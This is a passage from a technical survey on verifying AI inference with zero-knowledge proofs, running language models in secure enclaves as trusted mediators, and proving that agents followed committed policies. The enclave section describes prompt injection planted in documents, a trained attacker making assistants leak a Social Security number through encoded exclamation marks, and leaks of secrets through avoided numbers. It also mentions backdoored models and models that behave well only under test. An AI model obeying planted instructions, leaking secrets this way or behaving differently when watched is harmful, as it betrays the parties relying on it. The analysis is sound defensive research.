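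Auditors can search contracts and bank records for missing debts. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) proposes comparing the balance sheets that companies file with public registers against their holdings on the blockchain. These balance sheets include liabilities of every kind. The law can also make secret loans less useful, for example by refusing to enforce a pledge that the lender has not entered in a public register. The exchange could then use the register to show that nobody has an enforceable pledge on its coins.

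### Insolvency an hour later

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in the largest crypto theft on record (Banerjee, Reggiori Wilkes and colleagues, 2026, *Where Binance's $6.3 billion breach ranks in crypto's biggest hacks and heists*). Binance suspended withdrawals. Its earlier proofs could have been correct and still given no warning, because the thieves appear to have got in through an engineer's laptop (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*).

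Binance promised to cover the whole loss. EconoTimes' *Binance Sets Aside More Than $6.34 Billion to Cover Breach Losses* (2026) reported that it already held $5 billion in the affected tokens and was buying the rest. It had covered 90 percent of the stolen assets by 31 October, when it took a new snapshot for a zero-knowledge proof. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) cautions that such a proof does not guarantee later withdrawals or rule out another attack. Customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion after the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026).

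Hourly proofs would reveal a loss sooner than monthly ones, but an exchange without Binance's wealth still could not repay everyone. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring exchanges to hold spare capital or insurance.

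## Proving which AI model produced an output

A customer of an AI service can't see how the provider produces its answers. The provider might send some questions to a cheaper model, round the model's weights more coarsely than advertised, drop the start of a long conversation or reuse an old answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists these shortcuts and notes that each saves the provider money. If they happen only occasionally, customers can't detect them from the replies. An attacker with access to the server could also change what the model writes.

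A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. (Inference means running a trained model.) The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, W. For a prompt x and a reply y, it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the exact procedure for running the model and r is a seed that settles any random choices. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that the provider must not be able to choose the seed. Otherwise it could try many seeds and send the reply it liked best.

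Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that the commitment fixes a set of weights, but not the name a company sells them under. Someone therefore has to establish which commitment belongs to which model. An outside evaluator could do this by demanding proofs during its tests. Customers could then check that their replies come from the weights the evaluator tested.

### Making the computation exact

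AI models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a certain number of digits, so the result depends on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 added from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order can change with the hardware or with the number of requests the server handles at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and that affects everything it writes afterwards.

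A proof needs a function with exactly one correct answer, so developers replace the model with a slightly different version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, ranks the same next token first as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Cruder rounding can make a model produce nonsense, as happened when Lim and Yong stored some of a small model's intermediate results with 12 binary digits. Using about 24 digits fixed the problem.

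The provider has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof will describe a model they aren't using. If it serves the original, the two versions will sometimes produce different outputs, and even an honest provider can't prove those replies. Song argues that these failures could also leak information about a secret model, because they depend on its internal values.

### Proving a matrix product

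Most of a model's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, lets a verifier check such a sum without doing all the multiplications. Suppose the weights are 2, 1, 3 and 4, the inputs are 5, 2, 6 and 5, and the prover claims that the total is 10 + 2 + 18 + 20 = 50.

1. The prover splits both lists in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second. The weights become 2 + t and 1 + 3t, which gives 2 and 1 at t = 0, and 3 and 4 at t = 1. The inputs become 5 + t and 2 + 3t. The prover sends the sum of the products, g(t) = (2 + t)(5 + t) + (1 + 3t)(2 + 3t) = 12 + 16t + 10t².
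2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 12 + 38 = 50. It then picks a random number, say t = 2, and calculates g(2) = 84. The prover now has to show that the weights 4 and 7 and the inputs 7 and 8 give a total of 84.
3. The prover halves the lists again and sends h(t) = (4 + 3t)(7 + t) = 28 + 25t + 3t². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 28 + 56 = 84, picks t = 3 and calculates h(3) = 130.
4. Only one weight, 13, and one input, 10, are left. The prover shows that the committed lists really do shrink to these two numbers, and the verifier checks that 13 × 10 = 130.

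A prover that claimed 51 would have to send a false polynomial in the first step. Two different degree-2 polynomials agree at most at two points, so once the verifier picks a random number, the prover almost certainly has another false claim to defend. In the last step, the prover would have to change the committed weights, which it can't do. Solberg's system, also called Sable, picks its random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

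Every round halves the lists, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. To check the product of two matrices, the verifier combines the rows and columns of the result using random multipliers, which turns the claim about the matrix into a claim about one sum. The prover can use the Fiat–Shamir method to get the random numbers without exchanging messages with the verifier.

Real systems calculate modulo a prime, so numbers can wrap around, as in the range proofs. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹. The proof therefore has to include limits on the size of the numbers.

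### Proving the other steps by table lookup

Steps such as softmax aren't sums of products, so the whole-number version of the model can replace them with tables. If all numbers are multiplied by 100, a table for powers of e contains pairs such as (−100, 37) and (−200, 14). The prover then has to show that every pair it used is in the table.

Suppose each pair has a code number, and the prover used the codes 3, 5 and 3. It commits to how often it used each entry of the table, which is twice for 3 and once for 5. The verifier picks a random number α, and the prover shows that

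1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the prover had used the code 9, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(α − 9), and no counts could make the two sides equal except at a few unlucky values of α.

This method, called LogUp, has a loophole when the number of lookups exceeds the prime p. A prover could use the false code exactly p times, and its fractions would add up to p/(α − 9), which is 0 modulo p. Large models can exceed this limit. A text of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups in Qwen2.5-32B, and Sable's prime is only about 2 billion. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into batches smaller than p, each with its own counts.

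The proofs for the separate steps form a chain. The verifier starts with a claim about the model's output. The proof for the last layer turns this into a claim about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, and so on back to the prompt.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (spring 2026) presented a system of the same name that proves every token of a reply. It handles 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. It reached 1,855 tokens per minute when the work was spread over several machines.

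Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a zkSNARK for much larger models. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

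The speed comes partly from the model's design. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and FlashProve has to prove only the calculations with those weights. FlashProve also runs after the model has replied, so it can process all the tokens of a text together instead of one at a time.

The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before the first proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once and about 19 megabytes per proof. Checking a proof takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. It relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers.

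The figure of 110 tokens per second applies when FlashProve proves 24 requests together, which takes about 220 seconds. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17.41 tokens per second for a single request, so a full request of 1,024 tokens takes 58.8 seconds. FlashProve is thus the prover behind the 58.8 seconds per token that Merbaum and colleagues cite. Both single-request rates are correct, because 17.41 tokens per second counts the 1,024 tokens the model has read, while 58.8 seconds per token counts only the next token, which is all the proof checks by default.

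FlashProve also limits requests to 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages. The default check assumes greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, but many services pick at random among likely tokens to vary the text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Even then, Solberg points out, a provider could cut a reply short and the proof would still be valid.

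Anthropic's team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. These checks don't rule out a gap between the mathematics and the software, like the one that let Trail of Bits forge its quantum result. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and that people still have to compare them by hand.

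### Whole replies and longer texts

Sable, which also came out in November 2026, takes the opposite approach to FlashProve in several respects. The table compares the two. Sable's results are for a 4,096-token text unless otherwise stated.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion of 400 billion parameters used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, all 32 billion parameters used |
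| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | By default, one greedily chosen token | Every token of the reply, random choices and the end of the reply |
| Speed on one processor | 110 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The seed for Sable's random choices depends on a number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't pick the most convenient reply. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to recover them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. A commercial provider with secret weights would have to use FlashProve and accept that it checks less.

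Both systems require far more computing time than ordinary inference. FlashProve takes about 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own whole-number version of the model, an easier baseline than the highly optimised software used for FlashProve's comparison. At public processor rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

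Proving every reply would be too expensive for most services, but a provider could reply immediately and later prove a random sample chosen by someone else. With FlashProve, proving one reply in 100 would increase the provider's GPU time by 70 to 95 percent. At that rate, a provider that secretly used a cheaper model for every reply would have a 95 percent chance of being caught within 300 replies. If it cheated on only 1 percent of replies, it would reach the same chance of being caught after about 30,000.

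### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Providers can also save work by proving only part of each computation. In Lim and Yong's system, the provider divides the model into chunks and commits to the values that pass from one chunk to the next. It learns which chunks it has to prove only after making this commitment. It always has to prove the first and last chunks, which ties the proof to the prompt and the reply.

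Lim and Yong tested this on Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The prover had to prove the first and last of 163 chunks and three chosen at random from the rest, which took 21 minutes. If exactly one of the other 161 chunks was wrong, an audit had a 3/161 (1.9 percent) chance of checking it. Finding the error with 95 percent probability would take 160 such audits.

An auditor has to supply the random numbers that select which chunks are checked, after the provider has committed. If the provider generated them itself with the Fiat–Shamir method, it could retry in private until the selection missed the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

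Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is the work of an independent researcher. It also checks random samples, but of the ordinary floating-point computation. Each sampled step only has to be within the rounding error the hardware could have caused, so the provider can keep its usual software. The design also hides the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. In exchange, it tolerates some cheating. By default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply.

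This threshold determines the number of samples. If at least half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would still succeed with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴¹. FlashProve-Next samples three kinds of steps separately, so it takes 315 samples. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises this to 2,073 samples and takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song has produced such proofs in 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using fewer samples, but has run only partial tests on larger models. The argument that the fastest version reveals nothing is incomplete.

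*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a proof of the computation. The provider commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons would be less effective, because when a provider uses the wrong model, the errors tend to appear only in the later layers.

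The provider's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments, the method always detected a substitute model that behaved very differently from the right one. But nobody has proved that a cheating provider couldn't construct false values that pass. The method also reveals some of the weights. It makes most sense where a provider answers many questions and faces a penalty if caught.

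If the weights are public, a customer can check the matrix products directly, using a method that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the weights form a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4). In advance, the customer secretly picks the multipliers 7 and 2 and combines the rows into 7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15). The server then returns (16, 39) for the input (5, 6). The customer calculates 20 × 5 + 15 × 6 = 190 and 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 = 190, and the answer passes because the two results match. If the customer picks the multipliers from a large enough range, a server that doesn't know them is very unlikely to find a wrong answer that passes.

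Merbaum and colleagues' Maverick system, which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, uses this kind of check. The server does no extra work. The customer's program again handles the steps that aren't matrix products, and it needs at most 7 gigabytes of memory for Llama 4. However, the check convinces only the customer who holds the secret multipliers, so it can't settle a dispute in front of a third party.

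Other methods compare a provider's results with a fingerprint of the model's internal values, or rerun the request with the same seed. Song notes that these methods work only for someone who has the weights and the full prompt, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

### When the model calls a tool

An AI agent usually needs more than one reply to finish a task. A buyer's agent, for example, might look up a car's market price on a website before making an offer. zkAgent, a research system, extends proofs of inference to tool calls like this lookup.

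A proof of the whole exchange has to show that the model requested this price, that the website's answer went into the next prompt unchanged, and that the model then made this offer. The first and last parts are ordinary proofs of inference. The middle part depends on outside data, so the agent also needs evidence that the answer came from the website, such as a signature or a connection whose keys it shares with the verifier. FlashProve-Next also covers tool calls, but Song explicitly excludes the truth of their results from its guarantees.

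### True answers and safe models

Suppose a seller's agent writes that a car has never been in an accident and attaches a valid proof. The buyer knows that the committed model wrote this sentence in response to a particular input, but the model may have made the claim up, or the seller may have told it to say so. If the proof hides the seller's instructions, the buyer can't check whether the seller did this. To verify the car's history, the buyer needs a signed record from a garage or an insurer.

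A commitment doesn't make a model safe. If someone has trained a model to give harmful advice whenever a certain phrase appears, the commitment locks in that flaw along with the rest of the model. A proof can prevent a provider from showing auditors a fair model while giving customers a biased one, a practice Anchuri and colleagues call fairwashing. Regulators could similarly use proofs to check that a provider serves only models they have approved. But if a model behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, its proofs would be valid in both cases.

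## AI models in secure enclaves as trusted third parties

A proof of inference shows which model produced a reply, but it doesn't stop whoever runs the model from reading the prompt. This matters when two parties want a model to judge information that each keeps secret from the other. *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (Schneier, 2025) gives the example of two people who want to know which of their business plans is the riskier investment. Nobody can write "riskier" as a circuit, and running a capable language model on secret-shared text is far too slow.

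In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues proposed letting a model take the place of the trusted party P. They call the arrangement a trusted capable model environment. The parties first agree on four things, which for Yao's two millionaires could be:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- a prompt, which tells the model to answer "first" if the first fortune is larger and "second" otherwise
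- a limit on inputs, so that each fortune must be a 32-bit whole number
- a limit on outputs, so that only the words "first" and "second" can leave the environment.

The environment must keep nothing between uses and must control where information can flow in a way the parties can check. The model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a chip that has one open model built into it. The users X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to wipe its memory. They can then rely on the chip being unable to remember or send anything else, instead of relying on a human intermediary's honesty.

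Most of the practical examples have a yes-or-no answer. Research groups could submit their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could find out whether a company stores customer data unsafely without seeing the company's code. A landlord could learn whether camera recordings show severe damage without watching the tenant. A public model could read the secret parts of a program in an enclave and report whether they conflict with a user's stated concerns.

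### Which tasks should stay with cryptography

| | Secure multiparty computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted capable model environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compute an agreed function of private inputs | Convince verifiers without revealing the input | Solve loosely defined tasks on private data |
| Basis of trust | Hard mathematical problems, or parties that don't collude | Soundness and zero knowledge | A capable, trustworthy model |
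| Computing cost | Depends on the circuit | Depends on the circuit | One run of the model |
| Communication | Can be smaller than the inputs | Can be constant | Grows with the inputs, in one round |

Shumailov and colleagues would use cryptography for the millionaires' problem, which it solves with little computation. They would also use it when two companies want to count the customer age groups they both target. With five groups, the circuit needs only five AND gates and an addition. They expect models to become more attractive as circuits grow. But fast protocols can already intersect lists of a million items in seconds, so the size of a task seems to matter less than whether anyone can define it exactly.

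Models can also get exact tasks wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check three-colourings of 1,000 random graphs with 5 to 25 nodes. It was right 35 percent of the time and accepted only 14 percent of the valid colourings, while 83 percent of the colourings it accepted were valid. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of all the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about twice as often. Today's models are much more capable, but a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring without errors. Gemini succeeded more often when it wrote such code itself, so the researchers suggest letting a model write the program or circuit and leaving the calculation to conventional software or cryptography.

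For the remaining tasks, they concede that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography and that this is partly unavoidable. A proof of correctness needs a precisely defined function, and a question like "which plan is riskier?" doesn't define one.

### The first full implementation

Duddu and He presented a working AI trusted third party in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which runs language models in a secure enclave. Eighteen months earlier, in March 2025, Schneier had called the idea "mostly science fiction". An enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the people who control the data, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A cloud provider can therefore run the machine without seeing the computation. The enclave's attestation shows the parties which program is running.

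The system handles three tasks:

1. **Questions about a document.** Alice has a patient's notes, and Bob asks whether the symptoms fit a certain heart condition. He gets an answer but not the details that Alice marked as sensitive.
2. **Intersection by meaning.** Two parties have lists of suspicious bank accounts. One list includes a shell company that routes funds, and the other a front business with pass-through transfers. Exact set intersection would find no match, but a model can report that both lists contain shell companies.
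3. **Retrieval.** A physician asks which record in a private database describes certain symptoms. The server must not learn the question or which record answers it.

Two safeguards limit what the model reveals. The first is latent adversarial training, which the developers use to train the model not to repeat sensitive items. The method directly changes the numbers inside the model, rather than only searching for prompts that cause leaks. It finds the small change that makes a leak most likely, then adjusts the model to withhold the item even under that change. A penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour preserves the model's other abilities.

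A second model, the monitor, checks every output for sensitive items, including hints and paraphrases. If it finds any, a third model rewrites the answer without them. The main model also pads every answer to a fixed length, because the time taken to write an answer could reveal information such as how many categories two lists share.

The enclave signs hashes of the model's weights and of each private input. Another attestation links these hashes and the prompt to the output. Further attestations cover the monitor's verdict and any rewrite and, for retrieval, confirm that the model read every record. The parties can therefore check each step without seeing one another's data. This serves much the same purpose as a proof of inference and takes far less computation, but the parties must trust a key inside a chip instead of relying on mathematics.

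### Accuracy, leaks and cost

Duddu and He tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the table gives the range across them. The accuracy score, from 0 to 1, measures how well an answer matches the correct one. Leaks are the share of outputs that disclosed a sensitive item, even indirectly, when a malicious user tried to extract one.

| Task | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, full system | Leaks, model alone | Leaks after training | Leaks, full system |
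|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Intersection by meaning | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Retrieval | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |

An enclave alone isn't enough, because a model without safeguards reveals almost anything to a determined user. The safeguards reduced accuracy only slightly, except that one model's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on intersections. On general tests of knowledge and common sense, the models' scores fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

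The training occasionally increased leaks. When users asked one model to describe or spell out sensitive items during retrieval, the leak rate rose from 67 to 89 percent after training. The monitor and the rewriting then reduced it to 5 percent.

Answering a question about a document takes 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds and a rewrite adds another 29.4, so a flagged answer takes about 40 seconds. Hashing the weights takes about a minute but is done only once, and the other attestations add less than 0.2 percent to the running time.

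Retrieval is much slower because the model reads every record in a fixed order to hide which one is relevant. An observer who sees the access pattern then guesses the relevant record correctly 5 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for an ordinary search. At 2 to 3 seconds per record, searching 1,000 records takes at least half an hour, although one pass can serve several users. Duddu and He consider searches of more than 100,000 records prohibitive.

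A buyer and a seller who use such a system trust that the hardware is secure, the model does what they asked, nobody can manipulate it into leaking their private information, and its output reveals no more than they agreed to reveal.

### The hardware holds

Everyone who uses an enclave depends on its manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, users have to trust that the chips contain no back door, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, and that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically.

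In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness in current server processors. Encrypting the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so the encrypted memory still shows patterns. Fixing this requires changing the hardware.

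Attackers can also use TEE.fail to steal the keys that sign attestations, and SecurityWeek reports that they can then run AI workloads without any enclave protection. A dishonest host could therefore show both sides a valid attestation while reading their secrets. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position and lists the affected processors, which include the generation that Duddu and He used in their tests.

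The attacker needs physical access to a machine, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre. A large cloud provider with no stake in the sale is therefore a much safer host than the buyer or the seller. But an attestation signed with a stolen key doesn't show where the machine is, so the parties need other evidence of its location. Guards also can't stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

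### The model does what they asked

An attestation shows which program the enclave loaded, but not whether the program works well. The best evidence that a model can mediate comes from *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), which paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair agreed on a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised contract, which took effect only if both accepted.

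Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and mainly added terms the pairs had overlooked, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group without the model. Some of this difference may come from the extra attention people received in the interview, which the other group didn't have.

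The experiment used no enclave and didn't test attacks on the model. People revealed their interests only after fixing the price, so the other side couldn't use that information to change it. They could also read and reject the proposal, so a bad one would have done little harm. By contrast, two people who hear only that the second business plan is riskier can't check the answer, because neither has seen the other's plan.

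Schneier suggests that both sides test the model in their own labs until they are satisfied. Testing would reveal how often the model makes honest mistakes, but a party can also use its lab to find wording that makes the model favour that party's plan. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models make this easier. Keeping the model secret would make it harder, but full attestation is impractical unless the parties can inspect the weights and the code. Duddu and He tested whether attackers could extract secrets, but did not test whether a party could bias the answer.

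### Nobody can talk it into leaking

A party can hide instructions to the model in its own document, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a seller could add an instruction to its maintenance report for the model to state the buyer's limit. The leak rates of 0 to 4 percent suggest training and a monitor stop most such attempts. Duddu and He also tested attacks designed to get past both the model and the monitor, and found them ineffective after the training.

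These results probably make the system look safer than it is. The researchers counted only leaks of names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that a detection program had found in the texts, so they would not have counted a leaked reservation price. They also used the same model as the monitor and as the judge that counted indirect leaks, so both could miss the same hints. Even at a leak rate of 3 percent, a party that could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 46 percent chance of getting at least one leak.

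Some attacks are stronger than the two Duddu and He used, one of which picks from five fixed strategies while the other shows the model a long list of examples. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by trial and error against personal assistants that held a nine-digit US Social Security number. The assistants never revealed the number when simply asked, but the trained attacker got them to encode each digit as a number of exclamation marks. It recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter that looks for digits could have caught Claude in 69 of its 70 trials, because Claude also wrote the number in plain digits before encoding it. Gemini never did this, so the filter would have missed its leaks. Neither model had received Duddu and He's special training,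 so it is unknown how well that training would resist such an attacker.

Models can also leak private information without an attack. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark of negotiations between AI agents, GPT-5 had the lowest leak rate, but it still disclosed 25 percent of its private information when told what to protect, and 35 percent without that instruction.

### The output reveals no more than agreed

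A model's output can reveal a secret without stating it. Suppose a model is told to keep the seller's minimum price of 80 private. If the buyer asks for lists of random two-digit numbers, the model may avoid 80, and after enough lists the buyer can notice that it is missing. Fairoze and colleagues trained programs to detect such patterns in the answers of eight commercial models. They recovered every two-digit secret in their test from two of the models, and 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each one at random.

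Stricter instructions to keep a secret can make a model leak more of it. On Opus, the programs did no better than chance when the model had a terse instruction to keep the number private, but got 64 percent of the digits right when the instruction was long and emphatic. The leaks were largest when the request was for numbers, and responses to open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. But in a separate test, a trained program could often detect from routine emails and similar texts whether the model had access to a certain fact about its user, even when the text didn't mention it. A monitor that only searches the wording for the secret can't catch this kind of leak.

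The output limits that Shumailov and colleagues propose are a much better defence. A single yes or no can reveal at most one bit of information, however a party manipulates the model, but the party may still be able to choose which bit. For example, a buyer's document could instruct the model to answer "yes" exactly when the seller's floor is below 90. Repeated runs would soon reveal the floor, so the parties have to limit the number of runs here too.

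### A box that holds everything

Long before anyone proposed putting a language model in a secure enclave, Bogetoft and colleagues, who ran the Danish beet auction on three servers, objected to claims that a sealed hardware box could replace multiparty computation by taking in everyone's data and outputting only the result. They argued that even an unbreakable box holds all the data in readable form. Someone has to install, administer, update and back up the box, and parties with conflicting interests have to agree on how. The box is also a single point of attack, whereas reading the farmers' bids would have required access to two of the three servers. The team preferred to have each party use secure hardware to protect its own part of a joint computation.

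Attestation partly answers this objection. As long as the enclave is not breached, its administrator can't read the data or secretly replace the program. But the parties still have to agree on which version of the model to approve, who updates the firmware and where the machine is kept. The 2025 attacks also support the warning about a single point of attack.

The main reply is that some tasks have no practical cryptographic alternative. The beet auction needed only about 12 comparisons, while judging a business plan takes a language model, which multiparty computation can run only very slowly. With faster cryptography, the parties would no longer have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but the model could still misjudge a plan, follow hidden instructions or reveal a number by avoiding any mention of it, because a secure computation reproduces whatever the model does.

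The parties can still keep some private information out of the enclave. In the sale of a used car, a model in the enclave could read the confidential repair records and output one of five grades for the car's condition. The agents would then set their price limits and use multiparty computation to compute the price. Someone who broke into the enclave would see the repair records but not either side's price limit.

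## Proving that a decision followed a committed policy, and the gap to intent

A seller's agent may want to show every bidder that it kept to a price floor it set in advance. It can publish a commitment to its policy P, which is to accept any bid of at least 80. When it refuses a bid of 75, it proves in zero knowledge that P gives "refuse" for 75.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues call this goal procedural regularity. People subject to a decision should know that the same procedure applied to everyone and that nobody designed it to disadvantage them in particular. Cryptography can show that one policy decided every case and that its designer fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. Ordinary logs are weaker evidence because anyone who controls the computer can rewrite them.

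### Rules, whole policies and hidden properties

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent collects private quotes and places an order. The agent could prove that the order satisfies a public rule, such as "the price is at most 100". Many orders satisfy this rule, so the proof doesn't show why the agent chose this one.

The agent could instead prove that a = P(x), where P is a policy it committed to earlier. This is a much stronger claim, because P and x determine a. But the circuit then has to contain the whole policy instead of a single check.

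The agent could also prove that a hidden policy P has some property, such as "P never picks an offer that costs over 10 percent more than the cheapest". This proof has to cover every possible set of quotes, while a proof about one order covers only the quotes for that order. Testing can't establish such a property because it reveals little about untried inputs, as Kroll and colleagues explain. Rice's theorem, from 1953, also shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a program has a given property of this kind.

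A designer can get around this by writing a policy so simple that a short argument establishes the property. In Canetti and colleagues' example, the seller only had to prove that one hidden price was no higher than another, which guaranteed that honesty was the buyer's best strategy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar proofs that governments could use to show that secret records comply with secret rules.

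### What the systems for AI agents prove

According to Gopalakrishna, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, were the first to propose that AI agents prove compliance with a policy over private data. In their example, agents have a clearance and documents have a classification, each from 1 to 4. The circuit checks that both numbers are in range and that the clearance is at least as high as the classification. It can't check whether someone classified the document correctly.

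Adapala and Alugubelly tested Aegis only in a simulation with 1,000 agents. They drew the proving times from a distribution with a median of about 2.8 seconds instead of generating proofs. None of the 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never changed their strategy, so the result is weak evidence of security. They also warn that a faulty circuit could let agents break the rules unnoticed, for example if an overflow gave them extra permissions.

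Gopalakrishna's gateway, which makes real proofs in milliseconds, also proves that an action satisfies a rule. A governance team keeps a list of predicates and signs each one. The gateway checks the signature when someone publishes a predicate and whenever it reads one, so an attacker can't loosen a limit unnoticed. It issues a one-time number for each request, so an agent can use a proof only once. It also logs every result with a hash of the previous entry, which exposes later changes.

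The gateway refuses any order without a valid proof. In live tests, it accepted a compliant order and refused one with no proof, one with an altered proof and one over the limit. It contains no language model, so an attacker can't use a crafted prompt to get an order approved. The firm still has to trust the gateway, the signing keys and the source of the amount, and it has to close every other route to the market. The proofs don't hide when agents request them, so a burst of limit checks could reveal that a firm is trading heavily.

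Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out what an approval has to be tied to so that nobody can misuse it. Their prototype covers only part of the list:

| Tied to | What a cheat could otherwise do | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Use another agent's proof | Yes |
| The request | Get approval for one order and present it for another | Yes, for a plan as a whole |
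| The policy version | Present a proof made under a looser policy | Partly |
| The circumstances | Use an approval given under other conditions | No |
| A single use | Present the same proof twice | Yes, through the gateway |
| The action carried out | Get approval for one order and place another | No |

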